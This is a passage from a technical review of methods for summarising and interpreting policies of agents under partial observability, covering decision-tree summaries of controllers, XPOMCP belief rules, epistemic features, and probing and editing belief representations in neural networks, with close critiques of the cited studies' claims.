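| Observation | Move in the first node | Move in the second node |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | up | down |
| Yellow | left | right |
| Cyan | left | – |
| Green | switch to the second node | right |
| White | switch to the second node | down |

A mouse that starts at the bottom of the right-hand corridor goes up to the cyan corner, then left through yellow to white. There it switches nodes and goes down two blue cells to the cheese. From the bottom of the left-hand corridor, it goes up to the green corner, switches nodes, and goes right to white and then down. The mouse goes up on blue cells before the switch and down on them afterward, because once it has passed a landmark, any blue cell it reaches must be in the middle corridor.

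A mouse that starts just above the cheese also goes up two cells to the white junction, then comes back down, taking five steps instead of one. This would look like a mistake in a clip, but a user who sees the two nodes can tell that the mouse first had to find out where it was.

The tree for moves in the first node has two tests. If the mouse can go left, it goes left. If it can't go left but can go down, it goes up. If it can do neither, it has not entered the maze yet, so it enters. No tree in the controller tests whether the mouse can go up, so the user learns that this feature is irrelevant.

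Small trees still need checking. In the short version of the paper that Azeem and colleagues published at a conference in 2026, the text correctly has the mouse switch at the first node only on green or white. The transition table for that node also has it switch on blue, which would send a mouse in either side corridor straight down into a trap. The printed tree repeats the error, and tracing one path through it reveals the problem.

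### How much smaller, and whether smaller is clearer

Azeem and colleagues measured success by size, dividing the number of rows in each table by the number of questions and answers in the tree that replaced it. They took geometric means of these ratios.

| Benchmark set | Problems | Reduction in transitions | Reduction in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal with certainty | 11 | 13.5 times | 1.7 times |
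| Maximising the probability of success or the reward | 29 | 5.54 times | 1.66 times |

A few extreme cases raise the second set's average for transitions. In three of the 29 problems, the controller has only one memory node, so the transition tree is the single answer "stay". One of these trees replaces 4,912 rows. In 15 of the 29 problems, the reduction was less than threefold. Five of the 40 action trees were larger than the tables they replaced.

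Even after a large reduction, the result can also be too long for anyone to read. In one of the pursuit problems, the trees cut 296,100 transition rows to 14,003 questions and answers, which is 21 times smaller but still far too long for a summary.

Azeem and colleagues use a tree's size to measure how well people understand it. They argue that small trees are easier to inspect, but they did not test this on users. Merging shrank the Boxing machine from 1,274 nodes to 19 and made it misleading, which is a reason for caution. Their own refinement raises a similar doubt. For the first set of problems, the solver builds the policy backwards from the goal, and each new node may hand over to any node built earlier. In the refined version, a node may hand over only to the one built just before it, which can pass control on again without acting. With ten nodes, this cuts the number of destinations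 in the trees from 45 to 18, and the average reduction in transitions rises from 13.5 to 16.37 times. But a user who wants to know which node will choose the next action may now have to follow a chain of handovers.

### The rover that goes in circles

Besides considering size, Azeem and colleagues read the trees for several problems and asked themselves whether they now understood the policy, a test they call subjective.

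In one of these, a rover has to cross a six-by-six grid from the north-west corner to the south-east without entering a bad cell or running out of fuel. It starts with eight units of fuel and uses one for each move. The ground is slippery, so a move sometimes carries it two cells instead of one. The rover senses walls, its rough fuel level, and whether it is at a refuelling station, the start, the goal or the bad cell, but it doesn't see its coordinates.

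The rover's controller has five memory nodes. Its tables have 50 rows for actions and 555 for transitions, and the trees reduce these to 39 and 45 questions and answers. In the first node, the rover moves south if there are walls to the north and west, east if there is a wall only to the west, west if there is a wall only to the north, and north if there is neither wall. It refuels whenever it can. After refuelling at a second station, in the third row and third column, it switches to another node, goes south to the edge of the grid and then east to the goal.

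Azeem and colleagues could read complete English sentences like these directly from the trees. The sentences were exact but did not yet explain the policy. A person still had to notice that south, east, north and west meant "we are going in circles". The researchers say that the trees, unlike the original tables, made this insight possible, and they regard the trees as a first technical step towards explanations.

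"Going in circles" still doesn't explain why the rover does it. One move south and one move east take it from the corner to the second station only if it slips both times. A lap uses at most six units of fuel, so the rover can always return to the corner, refuel and try again until it happens to slip on both moves. The trees cannot show this reason because they describe only the policy, and slipping is part of the environment, so an explanation of the rover's behavior has to combine the two.

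In another problem, the trees added almost nothing because the controller was already a good summary. A robot starts in one of four places and can sense only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Its policy is to take one step south, three steps west and three steps south, then go east until it reaches the exit. Each node of the controller contains a single move, and the nodes serve only to count steps.

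The hardest case was a model of treatment for heart disease, in which the doctor sees symptoms and test results but not the disease itself. The first tree is sensible enough. It starts with an electrocardiogram, moves to medication or more tests depending on the result, and allows an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. The later trees choose among treatments at random, with fixed probabilities. Azeem and colleagues admit that these are hard to interpret, but suggest that a doctor could treat the more probable treatment as the preferred one. That seems risky because they trace the random choices to cutoffs, the points at which the solver stopped exploring the problem. A higher probability there may reflect where the computation ended more than which treatment is better for the patient.

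## Rules stated over an agent's beliefs

The trees for the mouse test only what the mouse senses, and its memory nodes hold the rest of what it knows. If an agent computes a belief, a summary can refer to that belief directly, with rules such as "go fast when the path ahead is probably clear". Even when the belief covers thousands of states, the probability that one simple statement is true, called an epistemic feature, is a single number that is easy to interpret.

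Two research groups have summarized policies as rules over epistemic features. In the first group's method, an expert writes the rule and a program fills in the numbers. In the second group's, a program generates the features and a learning algorithm writes the rule.

### A planner that never writes down its policy

*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) presents XPOMCP, a method for agents that use the planning algorithm POMCP. The planner represents the agent's belief as a large sample of possible states. If the path is clear in 910 of 1,000 sampled states, the agent gives that a probability of 0.91. To choose an action, POMCP draws states from the sample, simulates many futures from them and takes the action with the best average result. After the next observation, it updates the sample and searches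 again.

POMCP therefore computes an action only for the beliefs it reaches. No table or network contains the whole policy, so a summary has to come from traces that record the agent's belief and action at every step.

The expert first writes a rule template with some numbers left open, such as "go fast if and only if the probability that the path is clear is at least $x$". A solver then looks for the value of $x$ that matches the most recorded decisions. Suppose a trace has four decisions. The robot went fast when the probability was 0.95, 0.92 and 0.40, but chose medium speed at 0.88. An $x$ of 0.92 matches every decision except the one at 0.40. An $x$ of 0.40 also matches three of the four, with the exception at 0.88. The expert can rule out the lower value by requiring, for example, that $x \ge 0.9$.

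Mazzi and colleagues treat this as a MAX-SMT problem, in which a solver must satisfy certain logical conditions and satisfies as many others as it can. Each recorded decision adds one optional condition. If several sets of numbers do equally well, the solver picks the one closest to the recorded beliefs. A short rule will rarely fit every decision of a real planner, and XPOMCP lists the exceptions for the expert to examine.

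### When the robot goes fast

The main example is a robot that follows a fixed path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot doesn't know which, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ hidden states. The segments are divided into a total of 35 shorter stretches. On each stretch the robot chooses slow, medium or fast, and its reward is the length of the stretch multiplied by one, two or three respectively. The penalty for a collision is 100. At high speed, the probability of a collision is 2.8% on a clear stretch, 11% on a lightly obstructed one and 25% on a heavily obstructed one. After each stretch, an unreliable sensor reports whether there were obstacles.

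A belief here consists of 6,561 numbers, but the template uses only three: the probabilities $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the current segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. Each of them adds up the probabilities of 2,187 states. The expert expected the robot to go fast if the segment was very probably clear, if it was very unlikely to be heavily obstructed, or if some combination of "clear" and "lightly obstructed" was likely enough. The expert also required the first threshold to be at least 0.9. From 100 runs, or 3,500 decisions, the solver produced this rule in about 70 seconds:

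$$\text{fast} \iff p_0 \ge 0.910 \ \text{ or } \ p_2 \le 0.013 \ \text{ or } \ (p_0 \ge 0.838 \text{ and } p_1 \ge 0.132)$$

The rule disagreed with 33 of the 3,500 decisions. To separate serious violations from near misses, XPOMCP generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one closest to the belief behind each exception. It measures closeness by the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\big)^2}$$

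This distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that have no possible state in common. Mazzi and colleagues called a decision "unexpected" if the distance was at least 0.1, a cutoff they chose after looking at the distances in this task. The table shows the four decisions that met this cutoff and two that fell just below it. The last column is the probability of a collision at high speed, given the robot's belief.

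| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance from the rule | Unexpected | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| 0.261 | 0.461 | 0.278 | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| 0.671 | 0.198 | 0.131 | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| 0.678 | 0.228 | 0.094 | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
| 0.775 | 0.196 | 0.029 | 0.041 | no | 5.1% |
| 0.853 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.011 | no | 4.3% |

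In the first case, the robot went fast while knowing almost nothing about the segment. An engineer would want to see a decision like this, and it would be hard to find by watching 100 runs. The problem is too large to solve exactly, so the researchers had to judge the flagged decisions by hand.

### Reading the rule closely

The rule fits on one line and uses everyday concepts, but parts of it are easy to misread. The third condition seems to require some evidence of light obstruction before the robot goes fast, which makes no sense when a clear path is preferable. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the condition also limits the probability of heavy obstruction to 3%, which is probably its real purpose. It does this clumsily, since the rule allows high speed at a belief of (0.838, 0.132, 0.030), where the collision risk is 4.5%. It forbids high speed at the belief in the last row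 of the table, even though the segment there is more likely to be clear and less likely to be heavily obstructed, and the risk is 4.3%.

The second condition allows high speed whenever heavy obstruction is very unlikely, even if the segment is almost certainly lightly obstructed and the collision risk is 11%. This also affects the distances. For the second decision in the table, the nearest belief that satisfies the rule is about (0.36, 0.63, 0.01), which still gives light obstruction a higher probability than a clear path.

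In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) simplified the template for the same trace by dropping the third condition, and required a collision risk below 5%. The new thresholds were 0.910 for a clear segment and 0.011 for a heavily obstructed one. The rule again had 33 exceptions, so the third condition had not reduced their number. However, the solver checks the risk at only one belief, where both probabilities equal their thresholds. The researchers describe this as the worst case, but the rule joins its conditions with "or", so it also allows worse beliefs, including certainty that a segment is lightly obstructed. A few yes-or-no sensor readings may never produce such a belief, but a user can't tell that from the rule.

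The exceptions also depend on how much data the solver had. In a supplement to the 2021 paper, Mazzi and colleagues ran the original template on only 350 decisions and got thresholds of 0.900, 0.017, 0.714 and 0.113. The supplement also includes the decision at (0.678, 0.228, 0.094), with the same belief and action as in the table, but its distance from the rule is now 0.029, so it no longer counts as unexpected.

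### Finding a planner's mistakes

In POMCP, a designer enters the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward by hand. If this value is too low, the planner may settle on an action before it has properly tried the others. The resulting errors are irregular and hard to spot. In the speed example, the researchers had deliberately entered 90 instead of 103.

They measured how well XPOMCP finds such errors in the tiger problem, where they could compute the exact policy and so knew which decisions were wrong. The correct setting is 110. For each of three lower values, they recorded 50 traces of 1,000 runs. The template had the agent listen below one probability and open a door above another. It treated the two doors alike and required the agent to be more than 90% sure of finding the treasure before opening one.

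The baseline is isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points. The table gives each method's area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong decision as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 for guessing).

| Setting | Wrong decisions | XPOMCP | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 | 0.964 |
| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.992 |
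| 40 | 23.7% | 0.995 | 0.675 |

The abstract of the 2021 paper reports a gain of up to 47%, which is the relative difference between 0.995 and 0.675 in the last row. The gains in the other two rows are 3% and less than 1%. XPOMCP's advantage in those rows is that it raises fewer false alarms. At a setting of 85, average precision, which falls when a method flags many correct decisions, was 0.986 for XPOMCP and 0.057 for isolation forest.

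The comparison deliberately favors XPOMCP, because the researchers wanted to show the value of expert knowledge. Isolation forest assumes that errors are rare, but at a setting of 40 almost a quarter of the decisions are wrong. It also uses no expert knowledge, while the template nearly gives XPOMCP the answer. The template requires a belief above 0.9, which already rules out opening a door after a single growl, when the belief is only 0.85. The test shows that XPOMCP finds errors very well when the expert knows roughly what the right policy is, but not how it performs when the expert is unsure.

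In one trace from the worst planner, the solver put the limit for listening at 0.847 and the limit for opening a door at 0.966. The agent's beliefs cluster around 0.85 and 0.97, so the trace gives little evidence about the range between them, and the rule doesn't specify an action there. A single threshold of, say, 0.91 would misleadingly suggest that the researchers had seen the agent switch from listening to opening a door at that point.

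Of the 2,659 decisions in that trace, 1,058 broke the rule. XPOMCP marked 637 of these as unexpected, and they were exactly the planner's actual errors. In some of them, the agent opened a door at a belief of 0.50, when it had no idea where the tiger was. The other 421 were near misses, such as listening at 0.8471 when the limit was 0.8470. The exact belief after one growl is always 0.85, but the planner estimates it from a sample of 32,768 states, so its estimates vary by about 0.002. The third decimal place of a threshold is therefore mostly noise, and a summary could round it off without losing anything.

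### Whether the number comes from the agent or the expert

A threshold in a rule may reflect a limit the expert set in the template rather than the robot's behavior. With 350 decisions, the first threshold in the speed rule was exactly 0.900, the lowest value the template allowed. A user who reads "go fast if the segment is at least 90% likely to be clear" will assume that the 90% describes the robot.

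The 2023 paper has a clearer example, in which a rover moves around a grid with 11 rocks and uses a noisy sensor to judge which are valuable. Collecting a valuable rock earns a reward of 10, and collecting a worthless one brings a penalty of 100. The template has the rover collect a rock if it is valuable with probability at least $u$, and the expert requires $u$ to be at least 0.8. When the planner used 262,144 samples, the solver found $u = 0.835$, and the rover never collected a rock below that level. With 2,048 samples, the solver found $u = 0.801$, and the rover broke the rule 237 times by collecting rocks it believed were less likely than that to be valuable. The rover was far more reckless with fewer samples, but its rule looks only slightly more permissive because the expert's minimum kept $u$ from falling below 0.8.

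The rule can also change gradually as the planner gets worse. In the speed task, Mazzi and colleagues tried four values of the reward setting with the simpler template.

| Setting (103 is correct) | Minimum probability of "clear" | Maximum probability of "heavily obstructed" | Unexpected decisions | Failed runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.911 | 0.007 | 2 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.910 | 0.011 | 4 | 1 |
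| 70 | 0.898 | 0.027 | 51 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 0.070 | 171 | 31 |

Read on its own, the last rule describes a robot that takes slightly more risk and doesn't show that it fails on almost a third of its runs. In another task, a robot with an uncertain battery charge decides at each station whether to recharge, and the template compares its probability of reaching the next station with a threshold. The learned threshold was about 0.99 for all three planners tested, although one never ran out of power and another did so in 11 of 100 runs. The number of unexpected decisions, however, rose from 6 to 322. A policy summary that uses these rules should therefore include a count of the exceptions and a few examples.

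The battery rule also shows what an expert can contribute. With the next station three segments away, the robot's chance of reaching it is

$$0.04\,b_1 + 0.36\,b_2 + b_3 + b_4 + \dots + b_{10}$$

where $b_i$ is the probability that $i$ units of charge remain. Each segment uses up a unit 80% of the time, so a robot with one unit left gets there only if the first two segments use none. The expert has reduced the belief to one quantity that a user cares about. "Recharge if the chance of reaching the next station is below 99%" is easier to understand than any list of thresholds on the battery level.

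An expert can also be wrong. If the expert's template had the robot go fast only on heavily obstructed segments, XPOMCP would report many severe violations, such as going fast when the robot was 99% sure that the segment was clear. The expert would then have to work out whether the fault was in the template or the planner. Mazzi and colleagues call expert-written templates both a strength and a limitation. The templates let people investigate their own questions about a policy, but they are open to bias and don't work when nobody knows the structure of the problem in advance. A newer method learns rules from traces without a template, but it needs much more data. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) also uses learned rules to stop the planner from choosing actions that violate them.

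### Building the features automatically

*Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for an expert to guess the form of the rule. Someone still supplies a list of simple statements about the state, such as "the treasure is in the top left-hand cell", but these often come with the description of the problem. A program then joins the statements by "and" or by "or", with or without negations, to form every combination up to a chosen width, which is the number of statements in the combination. The probability of each combination under the agent's belief is called an epistemic feature.

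A small example shows why combinations matter. The state consists of two switches, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 at every step that ends with the switches equal. It can check whether they are equal, flip $x$, or do nothing. At the start all four states are equally likely, and the agent should check. It should then flip $x$ if the switches differ, and can do nothing if they are equal.

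| What the agent believes | Best action | Probability of $x$ | Probability of $y$ | Probability of "$x$ and $y$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states equally likely | check | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Switches equal, both 0 or both 1 | do nothing or check | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Switches different | flip $x$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The probabilities of $x$ and $y$ alone are the same in all three rows, so no rule that uses only these can choose the right action in every row. The probability of "$x$ and $y$" is different in each row, so a decision tree with two tests on it is enough. If this probability is 0, the agent flips $x$. If it is above 0 but at most 1/4, the agent checks. Otherwise, the agent does nothing.

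Laforest and colleagues call a policy "projectable" onto a set of features if the features contain enough information to choose its actions. Let $p(b)$ be the set of actions that the policy allows at belief $b$, and let $\Phi(b)$ be the list of feature values there. The policy is projectable if there is a function $\pi$ such that

$$\varnothing \neq \pi(\Phi(b)) \subseteq p(b)$$

for every belief $b$ in a given finite set. In other words, whenever several beliefs have the same feature values, at least one action must be acceptable at all of them. The program tests this by going through the beliefs and keeping, for each list of values, only the actions that every matching belief allows. If nothing remains for some list, the policy is not projectable, and the designer can try wider combinations. If the statements together identify every state, combinations that use all of them are always enough,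 because they recover the whole belief.

The same failure can happen in larger problems. In slides for *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025), an agent searches a grid for treasure while avoiding a monster called a Wumpus. The treasure is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and so is the Wumpus. Two beliefs can both match this description but pair the locations of the treasure and the Wumpus differently. If these beliefs require different actions, single statements aren't enough to determine the action.

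### Trees and weights

Laforest and colleagues write a projectable policy either as a decision tree that tests the features or as a table of weights with one number for each pair of feature and action. For each action, the agent multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. A projectable policy can always be written as a tree, but a table of weights may not exist for it.

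The weights may be harder to interpret than the researchers suggest. They take a higher weight to mean that the feature counts more strongly in favour of the action. In their switch problem, one valid table gives "$x$ and $y$" a weight of 1 for checking and "$x$" a weight of 0.1 for flipping. They conclude that the agent should be more inclined to flip $x$ the more it believes that $x$ is true. But the probability of $x$ is 1/2 in all three beliefs, so its weight only adds a constant 0.05 to the total for flipping, which makes flipping score higher when "$x$ and $y$" has probability 0. A user would learn a connection between believing $x$ and flipping it that plays no part in the agent's behaviour.

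The tree has a milder form of the same problem. The agent's choice depends on whether the switches are equal, not on whether both are 1. The statement "$x$ equals $y$" has probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 0 in the three rows, and it makes the policy easy to describe. The agent does nothing if it is sure the switches are equal, flips one if it is sure they differ, and checks if it is unsure. The program never generates this statement because it is not a simple "and" or "or" of the original ones. According to the slides, systematically built features may not be the most informative or the easiest to interpret.

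The number of features also grows fast. With 20 statements there are 40 features of width 1, counting negations. Allowing combinations of up to three statements raises the total to 19,800. Leaving out negations reduces the total to 2,680, and doing so made little difference to summary size. The trees used only a few of the features, but a table of weights tended to grow as the number of features increased.

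### Tests on four games

Laforest and colleagues used SARSOP, a standard POMDP solver, to compute policies for many small versions of four problems: the Wumpus grid, a rover that collects rocks, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and Minesweeper. They gathered every belief each policy could reach and required the tree or table to choose an acceptable action at all of them. Failures occurred in only two problems, and the results table gives them as a percentage of the versions tested.

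| Problem and failure | Width 1 | Width up to 2 | Width up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind, not projectable | 0.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Mastermind, projectable but no table of weights | 0.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Wumpus, not projectable | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wumpus, projectable but no table of weights | 2.31% | 0.53% | 0.53%, or 0% with negations |

Single statements were therefore enough in nearly every case, and the pairing problem from the slides never made a Wumpus policy unprojectable. This is good for readability, since "the Wumpus is probably in the next cell" is much easier to follow than a combination of three statements. The result may not hold for larger problems, because the tested versions had at most a few hundred reachable beliefs.

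The researchers also compared the size of their summaries with that of finite-state controllers for the same policies, counting the nodes of each tree and controller and the nonzero weights in each table. Controllers were generally the smallest, though trees with combinations of up to three statements and no negations came close and were smaller in Minesweeper. These counts are only roughly comparable, because a tree node contains a readable test, a controller node is only a label, and the count leaves out the arrows between nodes. Controllers also take less computation to run. The agent only has to follow an arrow, whereas with a tree over beliefs it needs a model of the world to keep its probabilities up to date.

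All the summaries grew roughly in proportion to the number of reachable beliefs, so the tree for a policy with many beliefs is too long to read. Noisy sensors make this worse because each reading can produce a belief the agent has never held before. Laforest and colleagues point out that this is why their rover reaches many beliefs even on a small grid. Mazzi and colleagues avoid this growth by allowing exceptions to their rules. Their speed rule has four thresholds however many decisions the trace contains, and it agrees with 99% of those decisions.

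A tree that is exact on a finite set of beliefs may also be wrong outside it. Suppose the agent with two switches starts out knowing that $y$ is 0. The probability of "$x$ and $y$" is then 0, so an agent following the tree flips $x$. It should check first, since $x$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Flipping leaves its belief unchanged, so the agent would keep flipping forever and earn a reward only at every other step. The tree correctly summarises the original policy only for an agent that starts with all four states equally likely, and a user needs to know this. XPOMCP's rules also come from limited data, but users can check them against new traces by counting the exceptions.

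### What a user would have to know

None of these papers reports a test with users. Mazzi and colleagues measured detected errors, and Laforest and colleagues measured size, computing time and how often a summary existed. Neither paper shows that people can predict an agent's actions better after reading a rule about its beliefs.

Users have trouble predicting actions from these rules mainly because they can't see the agent's belief. A user may have read that the robot goes fast when its probability of "clear" is at least 91%, but when it enters a new segment, the user doesn't know whether that probability is 95% or 60%. The tiger agent's threshold translates into a number of growls, but the robot's doesn't translate into a simple count because the probability depends on how many sensor readings it has taken and how reliable each one is. The rule becomes useful for prediction if the robot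 displays its three probabilities as it drives, which would be easy because POMCP already computes them. The trees for the mouse's controller don't need such a display because they refer to walls that the user can see.

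## Reading beliefs out of a neural network

A planner such as POMCP computes the agent's belief at every step, so a program can record it and look for rules. A neural network trained only to earn reward has only activations, the numbers that its units produce as they process the input, and nobody knows in advance what they stand for. Koul and colleagues sorted these numbers into a few nodes, but the nodes had no meanings attached. Researchers can supply a meaning by training a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations, such as the probability that the tiger is on the left.

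A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the correct belief. But the agent may ignore that information when it chooses an action, and its own belief may be wrong. Separate experiments need to rule out each possibility before a summary can present a decoded belief as "what the agent thought".

### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. Researchers run the agent, record its activations $a_t$ at each step, and use Bayes' rule to compute the correct belief $b_t$ from the same history. They then choose a matrix $W$ and a vector $c$ to minimise

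$$\sum_t \lVert b_t - (W a_t + c) \rVert^2$$

and test the result on steps that they left out of the training. The method needs a full model of the environment, because without one nobody can compute the correct beliefs.

*Emergent World Beliefs*, a 2025 study of a network trained on poker games, gives a reason to expect linear probes to work. The probability of the next observation is a linear function of the belief. In the tiger problem, if $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the chance that the next growl comes from the left is $0.85p + 0.15(1-p)$, or $0.15 + 0.70p$. A network that predicts growls well has to produce this number, and a linear probe can convert it back to $p$.

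### Recurrent agents trained on reward

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for beliefs in recurrent networks trained to estimate Q-values. In the T-Maze task, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor 50 or 100 cells long, and must turn toward the treasure at the end. In Mountain Hike, the agent heads for a summit but observes only a noisy reading of its altitude.

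The researchers estimated the mutual information between the belief and the network's memory, without decoding the beliefs themselves. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The researchers tracked this estimate and the agent's reward while training five types of recurrent network. The table shows how strongly the estimate and the reward were correlated.

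| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 cells | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 cells | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 cells, with random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown starting direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the 50-cell maze without random moves, the best networks had about 6.5 of a possible 6.67 bits, and no network with fewer than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

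These totals don't show which bits the network has. The maze has 102 states, 51 positions for each of the treasure's two possible locations, so 5.67 of the bits concern position and only one concerns the treasure. If the agent can recognise the crossroads, the treasure bit is all it needs to remember. A network could have all 5.67 bits about position and still turn the wrong way half the time. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating Q-values generally takes more information than acting well, so some of what a network stores may have no effect on its choices.

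The researchers also added variables that changed at random and did not affect the reward. The network's information about these variables fell during training. But with four of them in the maze, it still held more bits of information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant ones varied so much. A probe might therefore decode a quantity that the agent's actions don't depend on. The researchers did not test this by changing activations.

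### Transformers that predict symbols

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a hidden Markov model. Such a model resembles a POMDP without actions or rewards. The networks never had access to the model's hidden states.

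The Mess3 process has three hidden states, and the correct beliefs about them form a fractal inside the triangle of possible beliefs. A linear probe on the 64 activations of the final layer reproduced this fractal, even when the researchers trained the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences as a control, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

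However, Mess3 can't show that a network tracks beliefs. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains that its beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe would work just as well on a network that stored only the probabilities. Shai and colleagues' second process is a better test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 possible beliefs give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. The distances between decoded beliefs matched the distances between correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched the distances between next-bit probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$).

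For this process, no single layer contained the full belief, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all four. They also mention a hand-built transformer that performs the task perfectly without representing the belief linearly. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

The 2026 paper extends the result to off-the-shelf language models that read sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Its probes, trained on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000, fitted better than the controls, with larger margins where theory predicted them. These language models predict symbols and don't choose actions in an environment. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether their transformers use the decoded beliefs to compute new ones.

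### Editing a belief to see whether the action changes

Researchers test whether a network uses a decoded quantity by editing the activations so that the probe would decode a different value, and checking whether the network's output changes to match. They compare this with an equally large edit in a random direction, since any large edit may change the network's action.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) ran this test on agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agent sees a growing string of symbols. It chooses about half of them, and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent earns a reward only if the finished string obeys a rule, such as ending in 101. The hidden state records the string's progress towards satisfying the rule.

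Five agents learned the 101 task in the same way but from different random starting points. A probe could decode the hidden state well on average, but the edits produced the predicted action in only 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the agent. For two agents, the edits worked no better than random ones. A designer who finds that one agent uses a decoded state can't assume that another agent with the same training does too.

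In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited a language model that moves through a grid to fetch a key and open a door. The table compares the two papers' results.

| Agents | What the edit targeted | Intended action after a targeted edit | After a random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allchin, trained on reward alone (5) | hidden state | 4–47% | 4–7% |
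| Allchin, also trained to predict a state (7) | hidden state | 32–68% | 0–21% |
| Okcu and colleagues, language model | a particular move | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Okcu and colleagues chose the activations in the last row because those activations encoded how settled the language model's choice was. They never edited the model's belief about the grid, so the last row is not evidence that the model ignores its beliefs.

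They also proposed a way to compare actions with decoded beliefs without editing anything. The "belief-action gap" is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[g(s'_{a'})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[g(s'_{a})\big]$$

where $b$ is the decoded belief, $a$ is the action taken, $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from $s$, and $g$ is the value the agent seems to place on a state. The gap is zero if no other action looks better under the decoded belief. On average it fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had written out its reasoning. But the researchers inferred $g$ from the agent's own moves, and their estimate predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing. The first of the two gaps therefore reveals very little about the agent's consistency.

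Neither paper tests an agent that has to weigh uncertain evidence. The language model is given the whole grid, and in Allchin's tasks the history determines the hidden state exactly, so the agent only has to remember it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does involve uncertainty. It studies transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. The researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, and the predictions shifted to match the new belief. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that these transformers had learned how predictions depend on beliefs.

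The model in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) predicts actions from beliefs that it stores as numbers between 0 and 1. Flipping beliefs close to 0 or 1 changed its predictions a lot, while flipping those near 0.5 had little effect. The paper concludes that confident beliefs have more influence. However, the edits to confident beliefs were also larger. For example, flipping a belief of 0.9 to 0 changed it by 0.9, while flipping one of 0.45 to 1 changed it by 0.55.

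Edits can also redirect an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a more complex task. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find an agent's plans for its own route and for the boxes it pushes. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's memory made it take a longer route far more often than adding random vectors did. However, these probes decoded what the agent planned to do rather than what it believed about the world.

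### An agent that overcounts its evidence

Suppose an agent learned the tiger problem with a microphone that identified the tiger's side correctly 93% of the time, but now has one that is correct only 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, the correct probability that the tiger is there is 0.97. The agent acts as though it were 0.99, because it still gives each growl the weight that was right for the better microphone. Suppose also that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 500 instead of 100, and that the agent has one decision left.

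| Belief after two growls | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.970 | −5.4 | listen (−1) |
| Held by the agent | 0.994 | +7.1 | open |

The agent weighs the risk of opening the door properly, but it opens the door because it misjudges the evidence. If a summary shows that the correct belief was 0.97 when the agent opened the door, the user will wrongly conclude that the agent takes too many risks. Raising the penalty in training would be the wrong fix, because the agent needs to relearn how reliable its microphone is.

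The summary would also lead to wrong predictions. If the microphone's accuracy drops to 80%, two growls justify a belief of only 0.94. A user who has learned that the agent opens doors at 0.97 will expect it to wait for a third growl, but the agent will still open the door after two.

A probe would not reveal the mistake, because the agent's activations after two growls are the same with either microphone. A probe trained on the correct beliefs for the current microphone will output 0.97, and one trained on beliefs computed with the old microphone's accuracy will output 0.99. Both could fit their data perfectly. The number depends partly on the researchers' model of the world, and a perfect fit doesn't show which model the agent's behaviour follows.

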